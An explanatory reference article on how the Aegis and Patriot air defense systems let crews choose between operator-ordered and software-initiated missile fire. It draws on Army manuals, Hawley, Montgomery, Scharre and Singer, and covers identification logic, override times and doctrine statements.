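# Automatic engagement modes of the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems

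## What the two systems do and where a person can decide to fire

Aegis and Patriot are American air defense systems. Each links a radar, computers and guided missiles so that a small crew can shoot down aircraft and missiles. The US Navy operates Aegis on cruisers and destroyers, while the US Army operates Patriot, which moves by truck. Both entered service in the early 1980s, and several allied countries also operate them. On either system, the crew can choose settings in which a person orders each shot or settings in which the software launches missiles unless someone stops it.

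An Aegis ship protects itself and the ships around it, especially aircraft carriers and the ships that land troops. *The shield of the fleet*, a Navy article (Watermolen, 2025), dates the first deployment to 1983, aboard the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. The main radar, SPY-1 on most ships and SPY-6 on the newest, is a phased array, which steers its beam electronically from flat panels instead of turning a dish, so it can follow many objects at once. Some of the ship's missiles need a second radar, an illuminator, to light up the target during the last part of their flight. A Ticonderoga-class cruiser has four illuminators and an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has three, according to The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, an interview with Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. Newer missiles such as the SM-6 carry their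 own radar and depend less on the illuminators. The crew fights from the combat information center, a room of consoles inside the ship. The captain, or a tactical action officer acting for the captain, commands there while sailors at the consoles watch the air picture and the weapons.

Patriot defends fixed places such as air bases, ports and cities, and also army formations. Its basic unit is the battery, which has one radar and, according to the think tank CSIS's *Patriot* page, six to eight launchers. Of its two missile families, the PAC-2 explodes near the target and throws fragments at it, while the smaller PAC-3 destroys the target by hitting it. About 90 soldiers run a battery, but only a handful sit in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin with two computer consoles. The tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules, the tactical control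 assistant carries out the launch commands, and a third soldier handles communications. The battalion, one level up, has a similar cabin, where a tactical director and an assistant coordinate the batteries from its consoles, according to the Army's *FM 44-100-2*.

### The steps of an engagement

The U.S. Army's general manual for air and missile defense, *FM 3-01* (2020), describes an engagement as a sequence that starts with surveillance and detection, continues with tracking, identifying the target and choosing a weapon, and ends with firing and checking the effect. The Navy uses different terms for much the same actions.

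Software detects objects by picking their echoes out of the background, but people's earlier decisions affect what it can detect. Patriot's older radars cover only one sector of sky, so whoever points the radar determines which part of the sky the crew can see. On Aegis ships with recent software, the crew uses a planning program to divide the radar's effort between ballistic missiles and aircraft. Ships with older versions could defend against only one or the other at any given time.

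The software then joins successive radar echoes into a track, which it treats as one target. On an Aegis ship, a component called Command and Decision merges reports from several sensors into a single file of tracks. Operators can question what they see on the screen, but the software produces that display.

The next step is to classify and identify the track. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as a fighter or a cruise missile, and identification determines whose side it is on. Software proposes answers to both from the object's speed, height and path and from its reply, if any, to a radio query. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, gives people the job of supplying outside information and context. An operator may know things radar cannot measure, such as that friendly aircraft are due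 back from a raid in that direction or that an airliner left late. If nobody corrects a wrong label, every later step relies on it.

The software also estimates what each threat is aimed at and when it will arrive, and determines which weapon could intercept it. Patriot's software ranks hostile tracks by urgency and shows the ranking to the operators. According to the Army's *Field Manual No. 44-85*, the system then either engages automatically or waits for the operator's command, depending on its setting, and the operator can override any automatic decision to engage. Aegis software makes a similar calculation when it pairs missiles with targets, since it may be better to fire a long-range missile early or to wait and use a shorter-range one.

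Once a person or the software has ordered an engagement, the launch is automatic. Patriot's computer sends a command to the chosen launcher by cable or radio, and the missile fires. A crew can still prevent this by keeping the launchers on standby, where they will not fire even if the software has ordered an engagement.

Guidance is automatic too. The ground computer steers a PAC-2 missile close to the target. The missile then picks up radar energy reflected from the target and relays it to the ground, a method called track-via-missile. A PAC-3 missile turns on its own radar seeker near the end of its flight and homes in on what the seeker detects.

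The last point at which a person can intervene is after launch, and Hawley lists an in-flight abort among the Patriot operator's options. The U.S. Army has separate orders for stopping a shot. "Hold fire", the emergency order, requires the crew to stop firing and, where the equipment allows, to keep missiles already in the air from reaching the target. "Cease fire" stops further launches at a target but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold", which exists only on Patriot and on THAAD, another Army missile defense system, keeps the software from automatically engaging one named track. The Army says it is mainly for preventing a redundant engagement of a target that already has a missile on the way, rather than for giving a person a veto.

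### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about these weapons distinguish a person "in the loop", who must act for the weapon to fire, from a person "on the loop", who can only stop it from firing. The simplest test is whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. Hawley draws the same distinction between Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which the system will not fire until an operator authorizes it, and its automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it.

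The test of silence is useful because even specialists use the terms loosely. CSIS describes Patriot as nearly autonomous, with a person needed only for the final launch decision. That is true of the semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the launch doesn't need a person either. Calabrese told The War Zone that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop", but a moment later he described operators as in the loop, meaning that they know what is happening and can cancel an action. He called this command by negation, and by the test of silence it is being on the loop. He also said that Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from the first day and that the choice lies with the crew. This is a manufacturer's view of what the automation can do, and it is weak evidence of how captains actually set up the system on their ships.

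An operator who must press a button to fire is in the loop for the launch, but may be on the loop for everything before it. If the software labels a track hostile and nobody objects, the label stands, and the operator then approves a shot based on that label. Requiring a button press therefore doesn't guarantee that the operator judged the target independently.

### Permission to fire

In the U.S. Army, rules of engagement determine whether a unit that is able to fire is allowed to. These directives set when and within what limits U.S. forces may start or continue fighting. For air defense, they cover six matters: self-defense, the criteria for identifying targets, the fire control orders, the weapons control status, the level of command that may authorize a shot, and how closely higher headquarters controls the firing units. The choice between automatic and semi-automatic fire is not one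 of the six.

Engagement authority is the right to permit a shot. It starts with the joint force commander, who may delegate it to a subordinate. The level of command that holds it can differ by type of target, so a battery might be free to engage ballistic missiles on its own but need a higher commander's approval to engage aircraft. Against aircraft, Patriot crews typically receive an order for each engagement by voice or data link. The Army uses "autonomous operations" to mean that a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters and its commander must decide alone, not that the software is firing by itself.

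The weapons control status sets how sure a unit must be about a target, and there are three:

- Under weapons hold, the unit may fire only in self-defense or on a proper order from above.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- Under weapons free, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

The difference between weapons tight and weapons free is that a unit under weapons free may also shoot at the large class of tracks that nobody has identified.

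Many tracks fall into that class because of how identification friend or foe (IFF) works. The defender sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a valid code. In *FM 44-46*, an older Army manual for short-range missile crews, a correct reply in the secure military mode means a positive friend. Without one, the equipment sends a second query in another mode, and a reply there means a possible friend. No reply, or a wrong one, means "unknown". IFF can therefore confirm friends but not enemies, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

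How the crew should treat an aircraft that doesn't reply depends on the criteria in force. The U.S. Army lists failure to provide an appropriate friendly code as one example of grounds on which a commander may have aircraft declared hostile. Other examples are starting an attack and appearing to be in position for one. Under such criteria, a missing reply can change a track from "unknown" to "hostile", and weapons tight then no longer prevents the crew from firing on it.

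Weapons control status is independent of the automation setting. A Patriot battery under weapons free in semi-automatic mode may shoot at unidentified aircraft, but an operator must approve each shot. A battery under weapons tight in automatic mode has a narrower set of permitted targets, but the software will fire at a track it has labeled hostile unless the crew intervenes. Which battery is more dangerous to a friendly pilot depends on whether the weak point is the rule or the label, since a restrictive rule offers little protection if the software has misclassified the aircraft.

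### How much time there is

The case for automatic fire rests mostly on time, and a low-flying missile shows why. Radar waves travel almost in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. Air bends the waves slightly downward, and with the standard allowance for that, an antenna at a height of h meters sees the surface out to about 4.12 × √h kilometers. The missile's own height adds a similar term. For a ship's radar 15 m up and a missile flying at 5 m, the distance at which the missile comes into view is

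4.12 × (√15 + √5) ≈ 25 km.

A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 84 seconds. One at 900 m/s needs 28.

The crew gets only part of this time. Watermolen gives the response time of Aegis only as "seconds", so the division below uses round numbers. It assumes that detecting the missile and forming a firm track takes five seconds, that the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, and that the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship.

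| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to ship | 84 s | 28 s |
| Detection and a firm track | 5 s | 5 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | 5 s | 5 s |
| Missile's last 5 km | 17 s | 6 s |
| Left to identify and decide | 57 s | 12 s |

Fifty-seven seconds is enough to query a track, speak to a superior and press a button. Twelve seconds might be enough for a crew that is already alert and has permission to fire. There is less time if the crew wants to fire once, take five seconds to see whether the shot worked, and fire again if it didn't. Against the slower missile, the first launch can wait about 44 seconds after the track is firm. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have had to launch before the missile came over the horizon. The defender then has only one chance and usually fires a salvo of two missiles almost together.

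These figures depend on the assumptions. A sensor located elsewhere would change them most. A radar aircraft, for example, would detect the missile much sooner because of its height. Calabrese said that Aegis ships can now engage using data from sensors they don't carry.

The table also assumes a single missile. In a saturation attack, more weapons come in than the crew can handle one by one. If four of the faster missiles appear together and one officer takes them in turn, each gets three seconds. Equipment is also a limit, since a destroyer with three illuminators can support only so many of the interceptors that need them at the same moment. Attackers can make defense harder by mixing drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles that arrive from several directions at once.

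Commanders facing this may also lower the standard of proof for identifying a target. *JP 3-01*, the US forces' joint manual on air and missile threats, tells them to weigh confidence in an identification against the risk of getting it wrong. Under this guidance, they may need to accept less certain identification and more danger to friendly aircraft during numerous simultaneous attacks so that fewer weapons get through. Lowering the standard changes what crews are permitted to fire at, and a commander can do it with every system still in semi-automatic mode. But the same pressure is also a reason to use automatic fire, so a crew may well face both changes at once.

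A rocket motor launches a ballistic missile into a high arc that no aircraft flies. The U.S. Army therefore recommends basing the rules of engagement for ballistic missiles on their trajectory, and it treats them as generally hostile. The risk of shooting down an airliner or a friendly jet is lower than with other targets, provided that the software has classified the track correctly.

A missile launched at 45 degrees still takes only about four minutes to travel 300 km and seven and a half minutes to travel 1,000 km, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. The flight time in seconds is √(2R/g), where R is the range in meters and g is 9.81 m/s². Satellites can warn of the launch early on, but the battery can fire only near the end of the flight. Hawley judges that the details of such an engagement are too complex and too quick for a person in the loop, and that there is often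 too little time to ask an outside commander for approval. When there isn't time, a commander who wants the missile stopped must predelegate, which means giving permission in advance to fire under stated conditions.

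## Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes as first designed, 1970s to 1990

Patriot crews could give the software such advance permission by choosing the automatic mode. The U.S. Army's field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (FM 44-15-1, 1987) describes that mode and the semi-automatic one in detail. It replaced a June 1984 edition and was restricted to government agencies until September 1994. The manual, now public, explains how the software ranked threats but leaves out many of the values, because the Army put some of the numbers in a separate classified manual.

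Operators selected the mode at their consoles, but they had to follow their unit's standing procedures in doing so.

### How the software chose what to shoot

A crew set the identification mode and the engagement mode independently. The identification mode determined whether the software or an operator labeled a track as friendly or hostile, and the engagement mode determined whether the software or an operator ordered the shot. A battery in semi-automatic engagement mode could therefore still rely on the software to label tracks.

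The Army preferred automatic identification, even when a higher headquarters held the authority to identify aircraft. It reasoned that software with well-chosen criteria labeled tracks faster and more consistently than people and freed operators to handle unusual cases. In manual identification, every track started as unknown and an operator had to label it. In both modes, a valid reply to the secure IFF query made a track a "true friend". An operator could not assign that label but could revoke it.

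Automatic identification used a points system. The software compared each track's position, speed, IFF replies and any jamming with criteria that the crew had entered beforehand. A track gained points for meeting a friendly criterion, such as flying inside a safe-passage corridor, and lost points for meeting a hostile one, such as coming from an area marked as enemy territory. The software recalculated the total every few seconds. It classified a track with a high total as a friend or an assumed friend, one with a low total as hostile, and anything in between as unknown. It had three sets of point values, for peacetime, increased alert and war. Crews could switch between sets but could not change the values.

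The software then checked whether it was allowed to fire at the track without an operator's order. Friends were never eligible for automatic fire, and weapons tight and weapons free limited it just as they limited fire ordered by a person. Under weapons hold the software never fired on its own, but an operator could still engage a hostile track manually. Crews could also assign a separate status to a volume of airspace, such as weapons hold around an area where friendly aircraft refueled.

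An eligible track also had to threaten something. Each battery could store up to 16 defended places, with six active at a time, and the crew gave each a priority from 1 to 8. The battery did not count itself as one of these places unless the crew entered it. For each track the software calculated how long the crew could still wait:

time to last launch = time for the aircraft to reach the defended place − flight time of the missile.

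At zero, a missile launched immediately would just meet the aircraft at the edge of the defended area, and below zero, the aircraft could reach that edge before the missile.

The result was a ranked list, which the Army called the to-be-engaged queue. Tracks that an operator had already ordered the battery to engage went to the top. The software ranked the rest by the importance of the place they threatened, and within each level of importance it put the quickest intercepts first. A track with less than ten seconds to last launch moved ahead of these, and a track whose time had run out went to the bottom of its group. The software re-sorted the list every second, but the battery's display updated the order only when the tactical control assistant pressed the display switch. A blinking track number warned him that the order had changed. During a busy raid, a soldier supervising automatic fire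 could therefore be reading an out-of-date list.

### One track in each mode

Suppose that the software has just labeled an aircraft hostile and put it on the list, and that the battery is under weapons tight. At its present speed the aircraft will reach the edge of an air base in 200 seconds. A missile needs 40 seconds to get there, so the time to last launch is 160 seconds. The aircraft is still too far away for a shot with a good chance of success, and the software estimates that it will come within range in 25 seconds. (These figures are only an illustration.)

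In semi-automatic mode, the display counts down from 25. At zero the aircraft is in range, but Patriot does not fire until an operator presses the engage button. A shot fired within the next 135 seconds will still protect the base. If nobody presses the button by then, the aircraft can reach the base.

In automatic mode, the same column on the display also starts at 25, but it shows the time until the software fires. If the operators do nothing, a missile launches when the count reaches zero. They can stop the launch before then. They can also order an earlier shot themselves, because automatic mode does not switch off manual engagement.

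Automatic mode had one setting, the "operator override time", that protected the operators' chance to intervene. It was the minimum time a track had to stay on the list before the software fired at it, and a crew could set it anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds. A setting of ten seconds would not delay the shot at the aircraft in the example, which is out of range for longer than that. If the aircraft had first appeared within range, the software would have waited ten seconds, and a dash on the display would have shown that only the override time was delaying the shot. A setting of zero guaranteed the crew no time for review. The Army also required automatic shots to come in time to save the defended place, but it did not rank the two requirements. It is therefore unclear what the software did when the override time was ten seconds but it had only five seconds to fire in time.

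Before each launch, the software selected a launcher, reserved radar time to guide the missile and sent a final IFF query. A valid secure reply canceled the launch, while a valid reply in a less secure mode put an engage hold on the track. If the IFF equipment was not working, the software skipped the query and proceeded with the launch. After the intercept, it checked for signs of a kill. If it detected none within a set time, it evaluated the track for engagement again.

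The modes also differed in how they handled terrain and limits on missile use. The software could predict that an aircraft would pass behind a hill before the missile arrived, which might waste the missile. The Army advised operators to wait when this happened, but automatic mode did not wait. Automatic mode did enforce limits on missile use, while in semi-automatic mode the soldier giving engagement orders at battalion had to remember them.

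*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action, and at level seven it acts and then informs the operator. Semi-automatic mode fits level five. Automatic mode fits level six when the override time is long enough for a person to use, and comes close to level seven when it is zero. Two crews in automatic mode could therefore have different amounts of control, one with half a minute to veto an engagement and the other with no guaranteed time.

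### What the crew could stop

The 1987 manual describes many other ways the crew could prevent a shot, some affecting a single track and others the whole battery.

| Action | What it stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the track as a friend | New shots at that track | Shots at other tracks |
| Engage hold on one track | An automatic shot at that track | Shots at other tracks |
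| Cease fire on one track | New launches at it | Missiles already in flight |
| Hold fire | New launches and, where possible, missiles in flight | Tracking |
| Weapons hold, for the battery or one volume of air | All automatic shots there | An operator's shots at hostile tracks |
| Switch to semi-automatic mode | Automatic launches | Shots that an operator ordered |
| Turn a launcher's key to local control | Remote firing from that launcher | Firing from the other launchers |
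| Turn off the radar transmitter | All search, tracking and guidance | Nothing, and missiles in flight were destroyed |

Turning off the radar was the most drastic of these, because it also left the battery without its own radar picture. The launcher key was slow to use in a fight because it was on the launcher, and a soldier who turned it back to remote control had one minute to get at least 90 meters away.

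Two of the switches at the console had less effect than their names suggested. One deleted a track from the battery's files, but if the radar was still searching that part of the sky, it would probably find the aircraft again, and the battalion would send back the aircraft's old label if other batteries had been following it. The other switch marked a track as unknown. In automatic identification, the software then removed the existing label and assessed the track again. If an operator pressed the switch because he doubted a hostile label, the software could apply the same label again because the evidence hadn't changed, so he had to label the track a friend to overrule it.

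The battalion, which had up to six batteries, added another layer of control. Its computer kept a separate ranked list and worked out which battery was in the best position to fire. It could order automatic shots only through a battery that was itself in automatic mode and under centralized control, meaning that the battalion was directing its fire. The battalion could also change a battery's weapons control status over the data link, and the battery's computer accepted the change automatically. When one battery engaged an aircraft, the battalion's computer sent cease-fire messages to the others tracking it, mainly to keep them from using missiles on it too.

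In semi-automatic mode, a soldier at battalion could pick a track and order a battery to engage it. The order appeared as an alert at the battery, where the assistant had to press his own engage button. The battalion could also use a second command, "process for engagement", to pick the track and leave the timing to the computer. The Army's descriptions of this command conflict. According to one passage, the battery's assistant still pressed the button, but according to another, the battery fired "without further operator action". If the second passage is right, a battalion's order could lead to a launch without anyone at the battery deciding to fire, even in semi-automatic mode.

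### Aircraft and ballistic missiles

The manual describes a weapon for shooting down aircraft. According to the U.S. Army Operational Test and Evaluation Command's *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (1996), the Army first fielded Patriot in 1985 to defend against airplanes and helicopters. Hawley puts the first fielding in January 1984. Two upgrades that came after the manual, PAC-1 in 1988 and PAC-2 in 1990, added a limited defense against ballistic missiles.

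The engagement mode in the 1987 design applied to the whole battery. A crew could vary the weapons control status between volumes of airspace, but the manual has no separate engagement setting for ballistic missiles. One existed by the 2003 Iraq war, in which Hawley describes batteries as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", but he doesn't say when the Army introduced it. The safest reading is that automatic mode covered every kind of track in the late 1980s, and that later crews could automate fire at ballistic missiles while keeping a person involved in decisions to fire at aircraft.

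### Logic from a system built for nuclear war

In Hawley's account, semi-automatic mode gave operators slightly more computer support than Hawk, the missile system before Patriot, and kept them in the loop. Automatic mode was so different that he once asked a systems engineer at the prime contractor where its logic had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s and gave it up as part of an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union.

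This answer comes from one engineer, and Hawley published it decades later without a design document to support it. The Army also had some experience of automated air defense from Missile Minder, a command system that, according to Hawley and colleagues, recommended which unit should fire at which threat and could generate the orders for an air battle by itself if its operators allowed it. Patriot moved that kind of decision-making into the weapon. Still, the Safeguard story would explain why automatic mode left so little for people to do, since Safeguard's computer fought most of the battle once someone had given it permission to begin.

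That was reasonable for Safeguard's task, which was to meet the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. No airliners or friendly fighters fly there, so a mistaken shot would most likely waste an interceptor, while a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot's missiles fly through airspace that friendly aircraft also use, and some of those aircraft have damaged radios, are off course, or are jamming radars to protect themselves. Hawley objected that Patriot was much more likely than Safeguard to misidentify a track and that its users could not accept the same level of risk.

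He called the automatic logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. For example, suppose, with invented values, that the point system labels a track hostile at −50. A friendly bomber returning from enemy territory loses 20 points for its direction of approach, 20 for jamming radars and 20 for appearing suddenly from behind a ridge. The crew has authorized jamming and sudden appearance as grounds for a hostile label, which the 1987 software allowed. A working secure transponder would have overridden the score, but the bomber's was damaged in the raid. The software therefore labels the bomber hostile at −60, even though every rule has worked as written. An operator who was expecting the bomber might have hesitated, but the software could use that knowledge only if someone had entered it as a corridor or a label.

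Hawley also complained that automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the software's decisions during a battle. The 1987 manual supports this only in part. A crew could put one section of the sky under weapons hold and leave the rest under weapons tight. In automatic mode, the software would then fire by itself in the weapons-tight area, but a person had to order each shot in the weapons-hold area. Under weapons tight, the software also did not fire automatically at tracks it could not classify.

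The crew could not tell the software to fire at obvious enemies and leave doubtful ones to a person. Once a track was classified as hostile, the software ignored how narrowly it had qualified, so a track one point past the threshold was as eligible for automatic fire as one that met every criterion for hostility. Most of the important settings also had to be right before the shooting started, because a crew with several aircraft approaching had little time to redraw volumes or change criteria. Hawley's description is therefore too strong as an account of the controls, but it fairly describes what a crew could do about a single ambiguous track in a few seconds.

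### The argument over which mode to prefer

Hawley worked on a series of studies for Patriot's development from the late 1970s until the system was fielded. He recalls that one school of thought in the Army held that automatic should be the preferred mode. He says the studies supported the opposite view, that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its logic was too brittle, but he gives no test figures. One publication from the period, *Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators* (Hawley, Howard and Martellaro, 1982), presents a preliminary method for measuring and modeling operator performance, not a trial comparing the two modes.

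According to Hawley, those who favored caution prevailed at first, and the guidance that came with the first Patriot units directed crews not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode because the logic was already available and a mostly automated defense might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

The U.S. Army's 1987 manual contradicts this, at least for the years after fielding. It calls automatic the "preferred engagement mode," citing the expected intensity of future conflicts. A battalion could have 192 missiles ready to fire, and the Army wanted them to counter large numbers of attacking aircraft. Operators approving shots one at a time might not have kept up.

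The two accounts may differ because the Army changed its position between 1984 and 1987. The fielding guidance may instead have been a separate instruction that remained in force alongside the manual, or Hawley, writing some 33 years after the fielding, may have remembered the guidance as firmer than it was. He doesn't name the document, so the published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Still, the preference for automatic fire had reached an official manual before Patriot could engage ballistic missiles and four years before crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds. The manual isn't evidence of what crews actually did, and individual units' standing procedures could have differed from it.

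By 1997, the reason the Army had given in 1987 was weaker. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), the U.S. Army's field manual FM 44-85, was written for conflicts outside Europe, where an opponent might be unable to mount a massive Soviet-style air attack. It described ballistic missiles as perhaps the most alarming air threat in those regions. The strongest case for automatic fire was now the speed of a few missiles rather than the number of aircraft. The manual described what each software mode did but recommended neither. It left detailed techniques to a companion manual, FM 44-85-1, and planning data to a classified one, FM 44-100A. The Army had published neither as of February 1997.

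In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, Hawley (1994) proposed an alternative to choosing between the two modes. He explained that Patriot's contractor had written much of the decision logic permanently into the software, where operators could not see it. He wanted the rules stored separately, so that a crew could decide before and during a battle which rules the computer would apply and which the operators would apply themselves. The crew could then set automation at any level between semi-automatic and automatic, and vary it from track to track. For example, an operator could identify certain aircraft almost by hand and then leave the engagement to the computer.

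Hawley was not sure that adjustable automation would solve the problem. Operators would have the new task of deciding when to hand tasks over and when to take them back, and they might not stay any more aware of the battle or keep their skills any better. He planned to test the idea with soldiers on a personal-computer simulator, but the contract ended for lack of money before the version with adjustable rules was complete.

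## Aegis doctrine statements and the four levels of automatic fire

Aegis crews could already write and change their own rules of the kind Hawley wanted for Patriot. The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements. Each one combines conditions with an action, and the software takes the action when a track meets every condition. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the Naval War College, Commander Christi Montgomery (2019) compares doctrine statements to "if-then" rules in a computer program. She drew on a 1987 article by John Gersh, published four years after the first Aegis cruiser deployed, so the method is almost as old as the system.

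### How the statements steer the system

According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text from before 2000, the Aegis weapon system has nine main elements, seven of which have complex computer programs. Operators use doctrine statements to control three of those programs: Command and Decision, the Weapons Control System, and the program that runs the SPY radar.

Command and Decision, the central computer, controls the radar and weapons according to the doctrine statements the crew has switched on. The Weapons Control System then calculates the timing, intercept point and firing parameters, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for building and maintaining ships. Together these make up a firing solution.

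Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the Aegis missile defense program, explained in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that a target has already moved by the time its position appears on a screen. To calculate an intercept, the software has to estimate where the target will be when the interceptor arrives. It also has to allow for small errors in the ship's own position, the radar beam and the interceptor's flight.

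The simplest case is a missile flying straight at the ship. If the missile is R meters away and flies at speed v, and the interceptor averages speed u, they meet after

t = R / (u + v) seconds.

For a missile 22 km away at 290 m/s and an interceptor at 1,000 m/s, t is about 17 seconds, and the two meet about 17 km from the ship. If the crew waits 30 seconds before firing, the missile covers another 8.7 km, and they meet only about 10 km from the ship. Aegis's designers worried about such delays from the beginning. In January 1973 Wayne Meyer, the officer in charge of developing the system, listed reaction time among its five design principles. Druggan said this principle "leads to some level of automation."

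Montgomery describes crews also writing doctrine statements, some of them for specific threats, that make the radar search certain sectors more intensively. A statement can therefore affect how early the ship detects a missile as well as how it responds. More generally, the Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires manuals to explain how people can insert rules to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and surroundings.

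### One statement and two tracks

Montgomery gives five kinds of condition that a doctrine statement can contain:

- where the track is, including its range, bearing and altitude
- how it is moving, including its speed, its course and how close it will pass
- its identity
- its reply to an IFF query
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater

The Navy does not publish the doctrine statements its ships use, so the following example is invented. It is for a ship that expects cruise missiles from a coast to its east. Bearings are in degrees clockwise from north.

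*If a track is in the air, is flying faster than 250 m/s, is lower than 50 m, lies between bearings 020° and 110°, is less than 25 km away, and has the identity "hostile", then fire at it without waiting for an order.*

Two missiles now come over the horizon, and the software compares each with the statement.

| Condition | Required | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Air | Air | Air |
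| Speed | Above 250 m/s | 290 m/s | 245 m/s |
| Height | Below 50 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| Bearing | 020° to 110° | 065° | 065° |
| Range | Under 25 km | 22 km | 22 km |
| Identity | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile |
| Result | | Automatic shot | No automatic shot |

Track B is almost as dangerous as Track A. It would reach the ship in about 90 seconds, compared with 76 for Track A. But it is 5 m/s too slow, so under this statement the software does nothing about it. The crew can still see Track B and shoot it down if someone notices it and acts. They could also have set the minimum speed at 240 m/s, which would have covered both missiles, but loosening a limit also lets in tracks that nobody meant to shoot at.

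The software can compare only measured values with the limits, and the measurements contain errors. If the radar overestimated Track B's speed by a little over 2 percent, the software would fire at it. Montgomery points out that turbulent air and radar echoes from a coastline can also make a radar show false objects or miss real ones. A doctrine statement can't apply to a missile that the radar hasn't found.

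Another, less obvious weakness of the invented statement is that it isn't limited to missiles. A fighter can fly at 260 m/s just above the sea, so only the identity condition protects a friendly one. If the crew had written "not identified as friendly" instead of "hostile", the statement would also cover unidentified aircraft, including a friendly fighter with a broken transponder.

The crew could make the statement more selective by adding the closest point of approach, the shortest distance at which a track will pass the ship if it keeps its present course and speed. For a track at range R whose course points an angle θ away from the ship, that distance is R × sin θ. A missile 22 km away and 10 degrees off would pass at about 3.8 km. A crew worried only about its own ship might require a distance of less than 2 km, but the software would ignore this missile even if it were heading for the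 aircraft carrier that the ship is there to protect.

### What a person must do at each level

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the most detailed public account of how far a doctrine statement can automate firing. Scharre is a former US Army soldier who later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. His main source on Aegis was Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis Training and Readiness Center in Dahlgren, Virginia.

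Scharre describes four levels. The table below gives the human action each one requires, assuming the crew has already unlocked the weapons with the fire inhibit switch.

| Level | What the software does | What a person must do for a missile to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track and carries out the crew's commands | Direct the engagement and order the shot |
| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and fire |
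| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at a track that meets the statement's conditions | Nothing |

Despite its name, Auto SM won't fire unless the crew acts, so it keeps a person in the loop. The "SM" may come from the Navy's abbreviation for the Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor. Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop. Scharre doesn't mention any guaranteed delay before an Auto-Special shot, such as the override time that Patriot crews could set.

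Semi-Auto and Auto SM are harder to tell apart. Scharre says that Auto SM automates more of the process, but doesn't specify which additional steps. The difference could matter for human judgment, even though both levels require a person to act before the system fires. An operator who helps build the firing solution has more chances to notice something odd about a track than one who only approves a finished solution.

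A ship can use several levels at the same time, or "mix and match" in Galluch's words, because the crew sets the level for each doctrine statement rather than for the whole ship. In Scharre's example, one statement applies Auto SM to aircraft and another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

Suppose that the invented missile statement is active in Auto-Special, and that a second statement applies Auto SM to hostile aircraft above 1,000 m. A cruise missile, a hostile jet at 5,000 m and a slow drone that meets neither statement's conditions then appear together. If nobody in the combat information center does anything, the software fires only at the missile. It prepares a shot at the jet but waits for someone to approve it, and someone has to begin engaging the drone. The crew is on the loop for the missile and in the loop for the jet and the drone. An account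 of why an Aegis ship fired therefore needs to specify which statements were active and which of them the target met, because "in automatic" is too vague.

Crews can activate statements one by one or in groups. Galluch told Scharre that he would have grouped his so that a single button activated all of them if a large attack began. The captain approves the statements beforehand and decides when to activate them.

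Statements used together can conflict. Suppose the aircraft statement covered hostile jets at every height. A jet flying at 260 m/s and 40 m above the sea, within the missile statement's sector and range, would then meet the conditions of both. The software would have to wait under the aircraft statement but fire under the missile statement. Scharre doesn't explain how the software resolves such a conflict, but Galluch said he tests how statements overlap and what their combined effect will be.

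Montgomery found that operators were reluctant to let Aegis fire by itself partly because they didn't understand how doctrine statements interact inside the software. She cites an interview with Commander Joe McGettigan, who taught air defense at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers from 2016 to 2018. His opinion is well informed, but it doesn't show how many operators share the problem.

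### Singer's list and the "Casualty" mode

The political scientist P. W. Singer (2009) gives a different list of four Aegis modes, including one called "Casualty", in *In the Loop?*, a Brookings Institution article based on his work for the book *Wired for War*. His list has also reached a wide audience. Both lists appear below in order of increasing automation, but modes in the same row are not equivalent.

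| Scharre | Singer |
|---|---|
| Manual: a person directs the engagement | Semi-Automatic: people and the system together judge when and at what to shoot |
| Semi-Auto: the software prepares part of the shot, and a person decides | Automatic Special: people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out |
| Auto SM: the software prepares more of the shot, and a person must still act | Automatic: the system informs people but works without them |
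| Auto-Special: the software fires unless a person stops it | Casualty: the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit |

Singer and Scharre disagree about more than the names of the modes. Singer's list has no manual mode, and it places Automatic Special near the bottom of the scale, whereas Scharre places Auto-Special at the top. At three of Scharre's four levels, a person must act before the ship fires. In Singer's list, only the semi-automatic mode clearly involves people in each decision to shoot, although he says they can override the system in any mode.

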